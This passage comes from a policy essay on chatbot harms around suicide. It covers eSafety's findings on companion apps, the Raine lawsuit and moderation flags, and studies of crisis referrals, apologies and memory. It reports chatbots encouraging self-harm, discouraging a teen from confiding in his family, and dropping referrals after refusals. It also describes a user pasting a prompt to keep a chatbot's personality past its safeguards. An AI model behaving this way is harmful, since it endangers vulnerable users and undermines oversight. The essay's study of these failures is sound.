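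The count also depended on each company's terms, because eSafety asked only for reports that the company had confirmed as breaches of them. Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm, so a complaint about it could not be confirmed as a breach. Nomi's did not specifically prohibit instructions for suicide. A company can therefore keep its count low by prohibiting little or by having nobody to confirm reports. But eSafety's definition of self-harm material includes eating disorders, so some of the 642 reports may have had nothing to do with suicide or self-injury.

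Most importantly, the people in most danger have little reason to press a report button. Someone who already believes that they should die may take the chatbot's agreement as good sense, and someone attached to a companion may fear losing it. eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children suggests how much may go unreported. Of those who had used a companion or an ordinary AI assistant, 3% said that it had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body, which would be about 60,000 children in Australia alone. That figure isn't directly comparable with three months of reports, because the question was much broader than self-harm and covered everything the children could remember, but 672 confirmed reports worldwide is still very few by comparison.

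Among children whom a chatbot had upset, 45% had at least sometimes told the chatbot how they felt. If an app treated "that message frightened me" as a possible report and offered to pass it to a person, the company would hear from users who never look for a reporting form. The app would have to actually pass the message on, which ChatGPT could not do for Allan Brooks.

Other people learn of incidents from the user. McLennan describes a counsellor in Victoria whose suicidal 13-year-old client had turned to a chatbot for something like therapy and been told to kill himself. ABC, the Australian broadcaster, could not verify the account. The counsellor's first concern was rightly to keep the boy safe, but a report button inside his app would have been little use to her afterwards. Child protection already has a better arrangement in trusted flaggers, outside experts whose reports a company takes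 seriously. All 47 of the reports about child abuse material that Chub AI confirmed came from them. Counsellors and crisis lines could report harmful outputs in the same way, with the user's permission.

Without such a route, outsiders depend on publicity. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the Nomi case as *Incident 1041* because a podcaster took his screenshots to a journalist.

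Reports therefore justify acting on a particular case, but they don't reliably show how many cases there are. A provider that makes reporting easier should expect to receive more reports, and a regulator would be wrong to punish it for the increase. Automated detection can find some of the cases that users never report, though it also makes errors.

### What the companies changed

By the time eSafety published its findings, all four companies had changed something:

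- Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed its chat function for those under 18. It also said it was developing a way to detect negative emotional cues.
- Chai stopped offering free access in Australia, began to redirect some harmful prompts as users sent them, and improved its reporting system. Its Safety Center now says that users who express an intention to self-harm get a notice referring them to crisis services.
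- Nomi promised further age checks and improved its detection of self-harm material. It also gave every character a hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm.
- Chub AI withdrew from Australia by blocking users there. eSafety presents this as a result of its contact with the company, but dates the block to 1 October 2025, two weeks before it sent the notices.

Nomi's hidden instruction is close to what Nowatzki wanted. Glimpse AI had told him that it didn't want to censor its AI's language, but within about a year it was telling every character what not to encourage, apparently without banning the subject. It is unclear whether the instruction works. eSafety explains that the notices were one-off, so there is no second set of answers to compare with the first.

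By removing chat for Australian teenagers, Character.AI should prevent many harmful outputs, but it also removed the setting where the chatbot's own message could trigger an offer of help. Adults can still chat, and they would benefit from such offers too.

All these measures apply to future conversations. None of the companies is reported to have searched past conversations for harmful outputs or written to the people who received them. Chub AI's withdrawal makes such follow-up harder, because Australians who had a dangerous conversation there may no longer be able to open it and show it to a doctor. The withdrawal may not have kept people out either, because Chub AI had earlier responded to some Australian searches by suggesting a VPN, software that hides a user's location. A company that leaves a country could first give its users a copy of their conversations and a contact address.

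## Danger flagged by the provider's own systems: the case of Adam Raine

Software that scans conversations can detect signs of danger even when the user never reports a problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the company's own monitoring flagged hundreds of messages and that OpenAI never intervened.

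### What the parents allege

The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, wrote and no court has yet tested. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry and the rules of the road. Within a few months he was confiding in it, and in December he wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life. According to his parents, he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April 2025 and sent it photographs of injuries.

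ChatGPT often suggested that Adam Raine get help and then continued the conversation. It also allegedly gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice the danger and stop him, it allegedly urged him to make their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". If his family's lawyers have quoted the transcripts fairly, several of these replies were harmful.

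OpenAI's moderation software scores messages and pictures for how likely they are to involve self-harm, violence and other sensitive subjects. The parents allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm between September 2024 and Adam's death, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Yet the last photograph he sent, a few hours before his mother found him, allegedly scored 0%. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user between conversations, had recorded that he was 16.

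The parents say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse outright to reproduce a copyrighted book. In their account, no employee read the flagged messages and nobody from the company contacted Adam or his family. His parents learned of the conversations only because they searched his devices after he died.

### How far to trust the counts

The complaint doesn't specify whether the 377 flagged messages were Adam's, ChatGPT's or a mixture. This matters because a flag on ChatGPT's messages might have caught a harmful output directly. The lawyers also stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT encouraged him, because a message giving the number of a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

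It is also unclear when the software produced the scores. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time. But Tech Policy Press reported the same counts from the original complaint, and a company does not normally have to hand over its internal records until after it is sued. OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation software, so the lawyers may have run the family's transcripts through it themselves. If they did, the counts show what the software could detect, and OpenAI's own logs from the time might differ.

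There is less doubt that OpenAI was scanning conversations in some form. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that classifiers automatically block replies that go against ChatGPT's safety training. It also says that some content got through because the classifiers underestimated how serious it was. The lawsuit should eventually establish what the classifiers recorded about Adam.

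### Whether a flag is knowledge

The parents' lawyers treat the flags as proof that OpenAI knew Adam was in danger. There is a good argument for this if the counts are right and the company's software produced them at the time. A hospital that tests a patient's blood cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody opened the result, since the purpose of the test was to find out whether something was wrong. OpenAI likewise built its software to find dangerous messages, and it would be odd if the company knew no more after the software found them.

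The obvious reply is that a score is a number in a database, and a company knows something only when an employee has understood it. Danger is also rare among users, so most flags may be false positives. OpenAI made a related argument in a Florida court about a mass shooting at a university, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company said that it could not have known what a user planned before the shooting, and that it had no duty to warn.

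This reply works well for a single message that scores 55%, but not for 23 messages above 90% from the same boy, because chance would rarely produce that many errors for one user. A systematic error could still explain them. A novelist writing about suicide might set off hundreds of flags without being in any danger, and Adam allegedly told ChatGPT at one point that he was building a character. The flags alone therefore couldn't prove that he was in danger, but an employee could have read those 23 messages in a few minutes, looked at the photographs, and formed a fairly good idea of whether he was.

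A flag is therefore best understood as knowledge that there is something to check. Someone who leaves an envelope marked "urgent" unopened does not know what is inside, but we would still blame them if it held a plea for help. We would likewise blame a company that collected hundreds of warnings about one child without arranging for anyone to read them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a legal version of this point, a claim for "negligent undertaking", the idea that whoever takes on a protective task must carry it out with reasonable care.

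This view might discourage monitoring, because if every flag can later appear in a lawsuit, a lawyer might advise a provider to switch the monitoring off. Courts and regulators can reduce that incentive by treating a failure to monitor as at least equally serious. A large provider would struggle to plead ignorance anyway, because OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

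If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 1.2 million people, they would need 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time staff, and they would read the private conversations of many people who were never in danger. A provider would therefore have to rank the cases. Adam's would presumably have ranked near the top because of his age, the photographs, the reported attempts and the rising number of flags. Only OpenAI can find out how many other accounts appeared as serious as his.

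The ranking has to add up flags by person, because single messages are easy to miss. According to the complaint, Adam was sending more than 300 chats a day by April, so 20 flags a week would be about one in a hundred. The 0% score for the last photograph also supports adding up flags by person. Software that judged the picture alone apparently detected nothing wrong, but a person who had read the previous month's chats would have been alarmed at once.

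### What the provider should do with a flag

When a message scores high, the software can automatically block information about self-harm methods, show a crisis referral, and stop the chatbot from advising the user to hide things from their family. These steps do little harm if the flag is false, so a provider can take them on weak evidence.

Ending the conversation is riskier. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that OpenAI deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut people off when they mention suicide, because they find it jarring, according to a member of the company's safety team who spoke to the New York Times. The Raines see the same policy as a way to keep users engaged. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced its instruction to refuse requests for self-harm content with one to give users "a space" to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation".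 They also allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025.

OpenAI's reason for keeping ChatGPT in the conversation is decent, but like Glimpse AI's defence of Nomi, it justifies only listening, not the other things ChatGPT allegedly did, such as advising Adam not to open up to his mother.

Once flags accumulate, a trained person should read the conversation, within hours if the user is a child who has described an attempt. The reviewer should read the chatbot's replies as carefully as the user's messages. If the replies encouraged or assisted self-harm, the provider owes the user a correction, an apology and an offer of crisis help, not just another helpline number. Whether to also alert a parent or friend is a separate question, because an alert can put some users at greater risk.

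OpenAI already had people doing similar work. Its August 2025 post describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others and may refer an imminent threat to the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. This is a reasonable policy, particularly as an unexpected police visit can frighten someone in crisis. But a reviewer could write to the user without involving the police, and the post does not mention a similar review of conversations in which users plan to harm themselves.

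Doctors work under a much stricter rule. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and professor at Brown University, said that a doctor who thinks a patient is at high risk of suicide has a responsibility to intervene, even by restricting the patient's freedom (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*). He said chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline. Requiring a software company to have a human read the warning is a far smaller step than giving it a doctor's power to detain people, which few people would want.

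### OpenAI's response, August to November 2025

On 26 August, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was "deeply saddened by Mr. Raine's passing" and that its thoughts were with the family.

The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The post does not name Adam but mentions "recent heartbreaking cases". It is franker than most corporate statements about why safeguards fail. In a long conversation, OpenAI wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but break its own rules many messages later. The company planned to fix this and to add parental controls, quicker access to emergency services and ways to reach a trusted contact. It was also considering a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

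The parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI should have found the weakness earlier. They cite figures the company published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% when the test ran over several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, but a company whose users talk for hours should test long conversations.

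In September, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system flags the teenager as possibly in distress. Adam's parents might have learned of the danger in December 2024 if such alerts had existed then, worked, and covered his account.

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut replies falling short of OpenAI's desired behaviour by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation, with the smallest reduction, 65%, for suicide and self-harm. These figures compare the update with the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT was running in mid-August, so they don't directly measure improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI had separately said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in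 mental health emergencies. If OpenAI measured the same thing both times, at most about a quarter of GPT-4o's poor replies would remain, but it has not published the figures needed to check this.

In its 25 November answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he had turned to had ignored him. OpenAI attributed the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). It added that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm.

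Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

### Where the public and legal statements pull apart

In its court answer, OpenAI claimed that Adam had misused its product. The same day, it published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which offers the Raines the company's "deepest sympathies" and warns that the legal response includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

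The sharpest conflict is over what the company could foresee. In an August blog post, it said that long conversations can weaken ChatGPT's safeguards, but in November its lawyers described Adam's use as "unforeseeable". It is hard to call a breakdown unforeseeable when the company had already explained it, although the company might say that it learned of the problem only after April. The company wrote in the post that "we have learned over time", without giving a date.

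OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use also fits poorly with what it says about ChatGPT's design. The company trains ChatGPT to respond with sympathy when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, so it expects such messages. A rule against asking for advice on self-harm may help in court, but few suicidal teenagers will have read it, and those who have may only conclude that they should hide what they are asking.

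Some of the contrast comes from how litigation works. Defendants usually list every defence they might need, because they can lose the ones they leave out, and the string of near-synonyms for misuse reads like standard drafting. OpenAI can also admit that its safeguards sometimes fail without contradicting its denial that a failure caused this death. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, however painful it is for his parents to see them in a court filing.

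The more than 100 referrals are OpenAI's strongest evidence, because they make it less plausible that ChatGPT simply pushed Adam towards suicide. But each referral was presumably a response to something that looked dangerous, so the company is in effect arguing that its product detected the danger every time. That undercuts any claim that the moderation scores were just noise. And after the twentieth or fiftieth referral with no sign that he had called anyone, it should have been clear that referrals alone were not working.

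By November, OpenAI's lawyers had evidently studied Adam's whole chat history, since they based their defence on a "full reading" of it. The Raines received the findings through that defence. Viktoria's family had asked for much the same review and never received the findings. Press accounts of the filing focus on Adam's history and his use of ChatGPT, and mention no explanation of why the safeguards let the worst replies through.

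OpenAI might also have asked the parents what they wanted to keep private. Because the transcripts were sensitive, it gave them to the court under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

### What users already affected were offered

All the product changes protect people who use ChatGPT after the change. A better model improves only later replies, and parents can receive alerts only once parental controls are on. Neither helps someone who received a harmful output in March 2025, survived, and perhaps still believes what ChatGPT told them.

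OpenAI had good reason to think that such people existed. Adam was using an ordinary version of ChatGPT with the memory feature on by default, and the weakness in long conversations would have affected other users too. The company could use the flags to find them by searching the conversations it still holds for accounts with many high scores and having trained staff read the worst ones. It could then write to those users. The search would raise privacy concerns, but the software has already scanned the messages, and the company could limit human reading to cases where a harmful output seems likely.

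OpenAI's posts of August and November 2025 announce nothing of the kind. Nor does *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), in which OpenAI promises a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact and new tests that simulate long conversations. The company offers its thoughts to "all those impacted" and asks the public to "reserve judgment" while the courts establish the facts. That is a fair request about blame, but a court case can take years, and a user who is still in danger because of something ChatGPT wrote needs to hear from the company long before the case ends.

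### The lawsuits up to December 2026

The Raine case has not reached a verdict. At the end of January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered that it and similar cases go forward together so that one judge can handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12. Murphy paused them all until a trial judge took over.

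That judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' side in August, a year after the Raines sued. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six. Microsoft is now a defendant alongside OpenAI in the coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

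State governments are also taking action against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by attacking what OpenAI says about its parental controls, one of its main responses to Adam's death. Later that month, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Law, in *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), that OpenAI took their concerns seriously and was cooperating.

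On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long passages of text. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while its products did harm, including by promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

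These suits are mainly about what OpenAI told the public, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. A win would not automatically help the people who received harmful outputs, but the states could seek help for them, for instance by making any settlement depend on OpenAI searching its flagged conversations and contacting the users concerned.

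## What chatbots say in the messages that follow: tests and chat logs

The first chance to repair a harmful output is the chatbot's reply to the user's next message, when it can take back what it wrote. That reply comes within seconds, while the company may take weeks to find the output and write to the user. No published experiment appears to have tested such a retraction on people who had received a harmful output. The closest evidence comes from chat logs, simulated conversations about suicide, and an experiment on apologies for everyday mistakes.

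### Replies to suicidal messages in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read, so an AI model labelled them. Two researchers checked all 81 messages that the model had labelled as suicidal and agreed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

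Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases, so it did neither in at least a third. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The logs are evidence of how chatbots fail, but these rates cannot be applied to all users, because the researchers were looking for people whom chatbots had harmed. They invited volunteers through a survey advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusions.

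The true rate among ordinary users is probably much lower, although the sample also leaves out people who are still attached to their chatbot or too ill to fill in a survey. The 69 messages came from at most 19 people, so one person's messages could change the percentages a good deal. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the older model that Adam Raine used.

### Recognising danger and still doing harm

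*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots that notice a crisis often don't respond well. Researchers from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI tested the public versions of Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots. An AI model played six invented people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each had passive suicidal thoughts in some conversations and a plan in others. The researchers kept ten conversations for every combination of chatbot, person and level of risk, 960 in all, each 20 turns long.

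Another AI model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the chatbot had recognised the risk, and it labelled harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user or making suicide seem normal. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. In one, it told the widow that her wish to die was "honest, not bad" and said it would not suggest seeing a doctor. A Character.AI character called Therapist mocked a middle-aged man about his drinking and his wife's disappointment, even though GPT-5.4 scored it as having recognised the risk in that conversation.

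The companion apps were fairly good at listening without judgement but rarely offered a way to reach help. They gave some form of crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations about passive suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of those about a plan. The general chatbots did so in 82.9% and 96.7%, respectively. A provider would miss many of these failures if it checked only whether its chatbot noticed the danger or sounded kind, so it also needs to check whether the reply offers a way to reach help.

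The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they did not check GPT-5.4's labels against their own reading of the conversations. GPT-5.4's labels could also have been biased towards OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had at least five harmful instances in only 16.7% of conversations. Bias alone is unlikely to explain that result, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had an even lower rate of 10.0%. The invented users lived in Singapore and often used local English, which some chatbots may have interpreted less accurately than others.

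### When the user refuses a referral

Someone who has just read a chatbot's message that nobody would miss them may well refuse to call a stranger for help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond when users refuse help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with a statement adapted from a clinical scale, ranging from a wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user refused, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The scripted user then changed the subject to medieval history.

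In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help, nearly always naming a specific service. The chatbots differed greatly in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the recommendation after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

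| Chatbot | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that asked what stood in the way | Conversations recommending help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
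| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

None of these chatbots did everything well. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice but almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety but rarely repeated its advice to contact someone. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, once answered a user's refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Across all 17 chatbots, 8,818 replies urged the user to seek help, but only 2.0% of those replies asked what was stopping them.

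Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and each newer version stopped recommending help sooner. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs but barely changed in Anthropic's, which were already near zero. The trend is worrying, but the measure is strict because it ends at the first reply without a recommendation. In two of the five pairs, the newer version was more likely to bring up help again after the change of subject. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 76.0% of conversations, compared with 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Some newer models may therefore be delaying the recommendation until a better moment, which could be sensible if the user is still there by then.

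The script has other limits. Real people soften their refusals or explain them, and every conversation was in English. The researchers also tested the models directly, not through the companies' apps. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates technology for families, reported that Claude kept offering crisis resources when testers pushed back or changed the subject, so the apps may do better.

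A start-up that pays to use another company's model can't count on the safeguards in that company's own app. In the safety report for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic acknowledged that some replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It said new instructions in its own app had largely dealt with the problem and that it was working on the model itself for future releases. Until those releases, another company using the same model would have to write and test its own instructions.

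### What an apology from a chatbot can do

If a chatbot retracts a message, it will probably also apologise. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies to a fictional user, Alice. The chatbot had given her the wrong time for a reservation, invented an academic reference, or suggested nursing and teaching because she was a woman. A rote apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one described how the mistake might affect her. All of them ended with the same corrected answer.

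Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and liked rote ones least. For the invented reference, they had no clear favorite. For the gender stereotype, they preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one did no better than a bare "I'm sorry". Some felt the chatbot was making excuses by blaming its training data.

The stereotype is the closest of the three mistakes to a harmful output because it wronged Alice personally instead of just wasting her time. This case suggests that a chatbot should admit what it did to the user and avoid explanations that shift the blame. Ashktorab and colleagues also argue, based on the philosophy of apology rather than their data, that a rote apology for serious harm may be insulting. That seems right when a chatbot has just encouraged someone to die.

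The overall preference for explanations in the experiment doesn't carry over to explanations written by a chatbot, because researchers wrote the ones tested. A chatbot usually can't reliably determine why it produced a sentence and may make up a reason. One allegedly gave Michael Lines an invented account of his survival. The company should explain the cause after someone has investigated.

The mistakes in the experiment were also easy to correct. Alice got the right reservation time and thanked the chatbot, but no corrected answer can undo a message that encouraged suicide. Participants chose the apology they liked, which might not be the one that would help a person in danger. Those who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to prefer empathic apologies. Heavy users of companion apps probably enjoy such conversation too, and a very warm apology may be risky for them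 because it can deepen their attachment to the chatbot that harmed them.

An apology also needs someone who can accept blame and promise to change. By writing "I'm sorry", a chatbot can at least tell the user that the earlier message was wrong, but it can't discipline anyone, pay for treatment or redesign itself. The company still owes its own apology, and hospitals have more practice than AI companies at making them.

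### What a corrective message needs

The chatbot should retract the specific harmful claim it made. If it has told someone that their family would be better off without them, a kind message about how hard things must be does not retract that claim. The user might reasonably conclude that the chatbot still believes it but is being tactful. The correction should repeat the claim once, briefly, so that the user knows which message was wrong. However, the chatbot should not repeat dangerous information. It should say only that it should not have given the information, and ask the user to put anything they could use to hurt themselves out of reach.

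When a chatbot corrects a harmful message, it should be kind but not intimate. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, the chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return within three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after romantic messages, though the romance may not be the reason, since the most attached users would probably have talked for longer anyway. A chatbot that says it loves the user while taking back a harmful message makes it harder for the user to turn to someone else. A chatbot playing a companion character should also drop the role before it corrects anything.

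The crisis contacts have to work where the user is. Liao and colleagues quote a reply in which Grok 4.3 gave two American crisis numbers to the 13-year-old girl they had modelled on life in Singapore. She may not have told it where she was. In the same reply, Grok told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish, so the referral came with a harmful message. A model often has no information about the user's country, but the app can usually estimate it. The crisis banner in Claude's app, for instance, uses a directory from ThroughLine that Anthropic says covers more than 170 countries. The contacts also have to work in the user's language. Viktoria was writing in Russian from Poland, so a Polish number might have been little use to her unless someone there spoke Russian or Ukrainian.

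Finally, the chatbot shouldn't give up when the user says no. Under Anthropic's published protocol, Claude should stay supportive and encourage users to connect with other people. In the tests, however, Claude Opus 5.5 urged the user to seek outside help in only 2.6% of its replies to refusals. Repeating the same phone number ten times is not much better, since it treats the user as if they hadn't heard it. The chatbot could ask what makes calling difficult and then suggest something that fits the answer. A person who is afraid of being overheard could text, and one who dreads talking to strangers could ask a friend to come round. If the user changes the subject, the chatbot can discuss the new subject for a while and then ask again whether they are safe.

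Nobody knows how much persistence is best. Nepal and colleagues note that researchers have yet to test which kind helps people seek care. It is also unclear whether crisis lines reduce self-harm. Still, when a chatbot has just made the danger worse, stopping after the user refuses help once is hard to defend, and the chatbot should offer help at least as persistently as it did harm.

For an adult in the United States, a correction might read:

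> I said earlier that your family would be better off without you. That was wrong, and I'm sorry. I had no basis for saying it. Please don't act on it. Are you in danger of hurting yourself right now? If you are, call 911. You can also call or text 988 at any hour to reach a trained person. I'm a computer program, so I can't come to you or check on you later. Is there someone who could be with you tonight? If you don't want to contact anyone, you can tell me what makes it hard, and I'll suggest another way.

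This message doesn't explain the mistake, because the chatbot has no information about the cause. It also doesn't promise an investigation, whereas ChatGPT allegedly promised one to Allan Brooks. Clinicians and people who have been suicidal should test any such wording before a provider uses it.

### How history and memory bring the harmful message back

A good correction can fail if the chatbot later returns to its harmful message. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the earlier messages in that chat, so the harmful output can make every later reply more likely to be harmful too.

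Anthropic has tested how well its models respond when a conversation has already gone wrong. It used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared with the company, and asked newer models to continue them from the middle. Many of the conversations were with older models that had sometimes replied badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73%, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 36%. These models are now about a year old or more, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal after a conversation has gone wrong. The scores are weaker evidence of whether a model corrects the earlier mistake, since a reply could presumably count as appropriate without mentioning it. The user would then have two contradictory messages and no retraction.

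Saved memory causes a different problem because it carries short notes, rather than the whole chat, into later conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a model a question that someone holding that belief would get wrong. They counted how often the model adopted the user's mistake on questions it answered correctly without any earlier conversation.

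When GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier chat, it made this switch on 5.7% of the moral questions. When it had notes from the memory system Mem0 instead, it did so on 41.2%. The rates with two other memory systems were 34.3% and 18.1%. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where no system exceeded 3.7%. The most likely cause is that the memory systems saved what the user said but not the assistant's objections. On moral questions with Mem0, it made little difference whether the assistant had supported the mistake or criticised it. But when the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

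If a user writes that they are a burden and the chatbot agrees, then retracts this a minute later, the memory system might save only that the user is a burden to their family. The chatbot would then start the next conversation with that memory but no record of the retraction. Bensal and colleagues didn't test conversations about suicide, and the mistakes in their study began with the user. They also tested memory products sold to developers, which may work differently from the memory built into ChatGPT or a companion app. Still, *PersistBench* (2026) also found a problem with stored memories. It tested whether they made 18 models too agreeable, and the median failure rate was above 90%.

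Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by storing the assistant's messages or a summary of the conversation. After a harmful output, a provider could likewise save the retraction and delete any note that presents the harmful claim as fact. It shouldn't rely on the user to confirm the correction, even though this worked well in the experiment, because a suicidal person has more urgent concerns.

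The new note must not suggest that the crisis is over. *MemEvoBench* (2026), another test of memory, describes a chatbot that recalls its earlier reassurance and uses it to play down symptoms that have since worsened. OpenAI already uses "safety summaries", which carry safety-related context from one ChatGPT conversation to another. It says mental health experts advised it on when to create them and how long ChatGPT should consider them. The company presents the summaries as a way to spot potentially harmful intent across conversations. They could also record that ChatGPT itself had written something harmful, so that it doesn't repeat it.

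Some users bring the old chatbot back themselves. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that message into several conversations. Others feared the company would erase "their" chatbot, and the researchers thought this fear fed delusions about AI developers. A provider that changes a chatbot's memory should therefore tell the user what it changed and why, and let them keep a copy of the conversation, which may help them get treatment, as it did for Viktoria.

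### Whether to end the chat

The case for closing the conversation is that a chatbot that has encouraged suicide once may do so again. A short interruption isn't enough. In one conversation that Liao and colleagues collected, a Character.AI character discussed a man's suicidal plans for 18 turns before a content filter interrupted the conversation. The character continued on the next turn and never offered the man any crisis contact.

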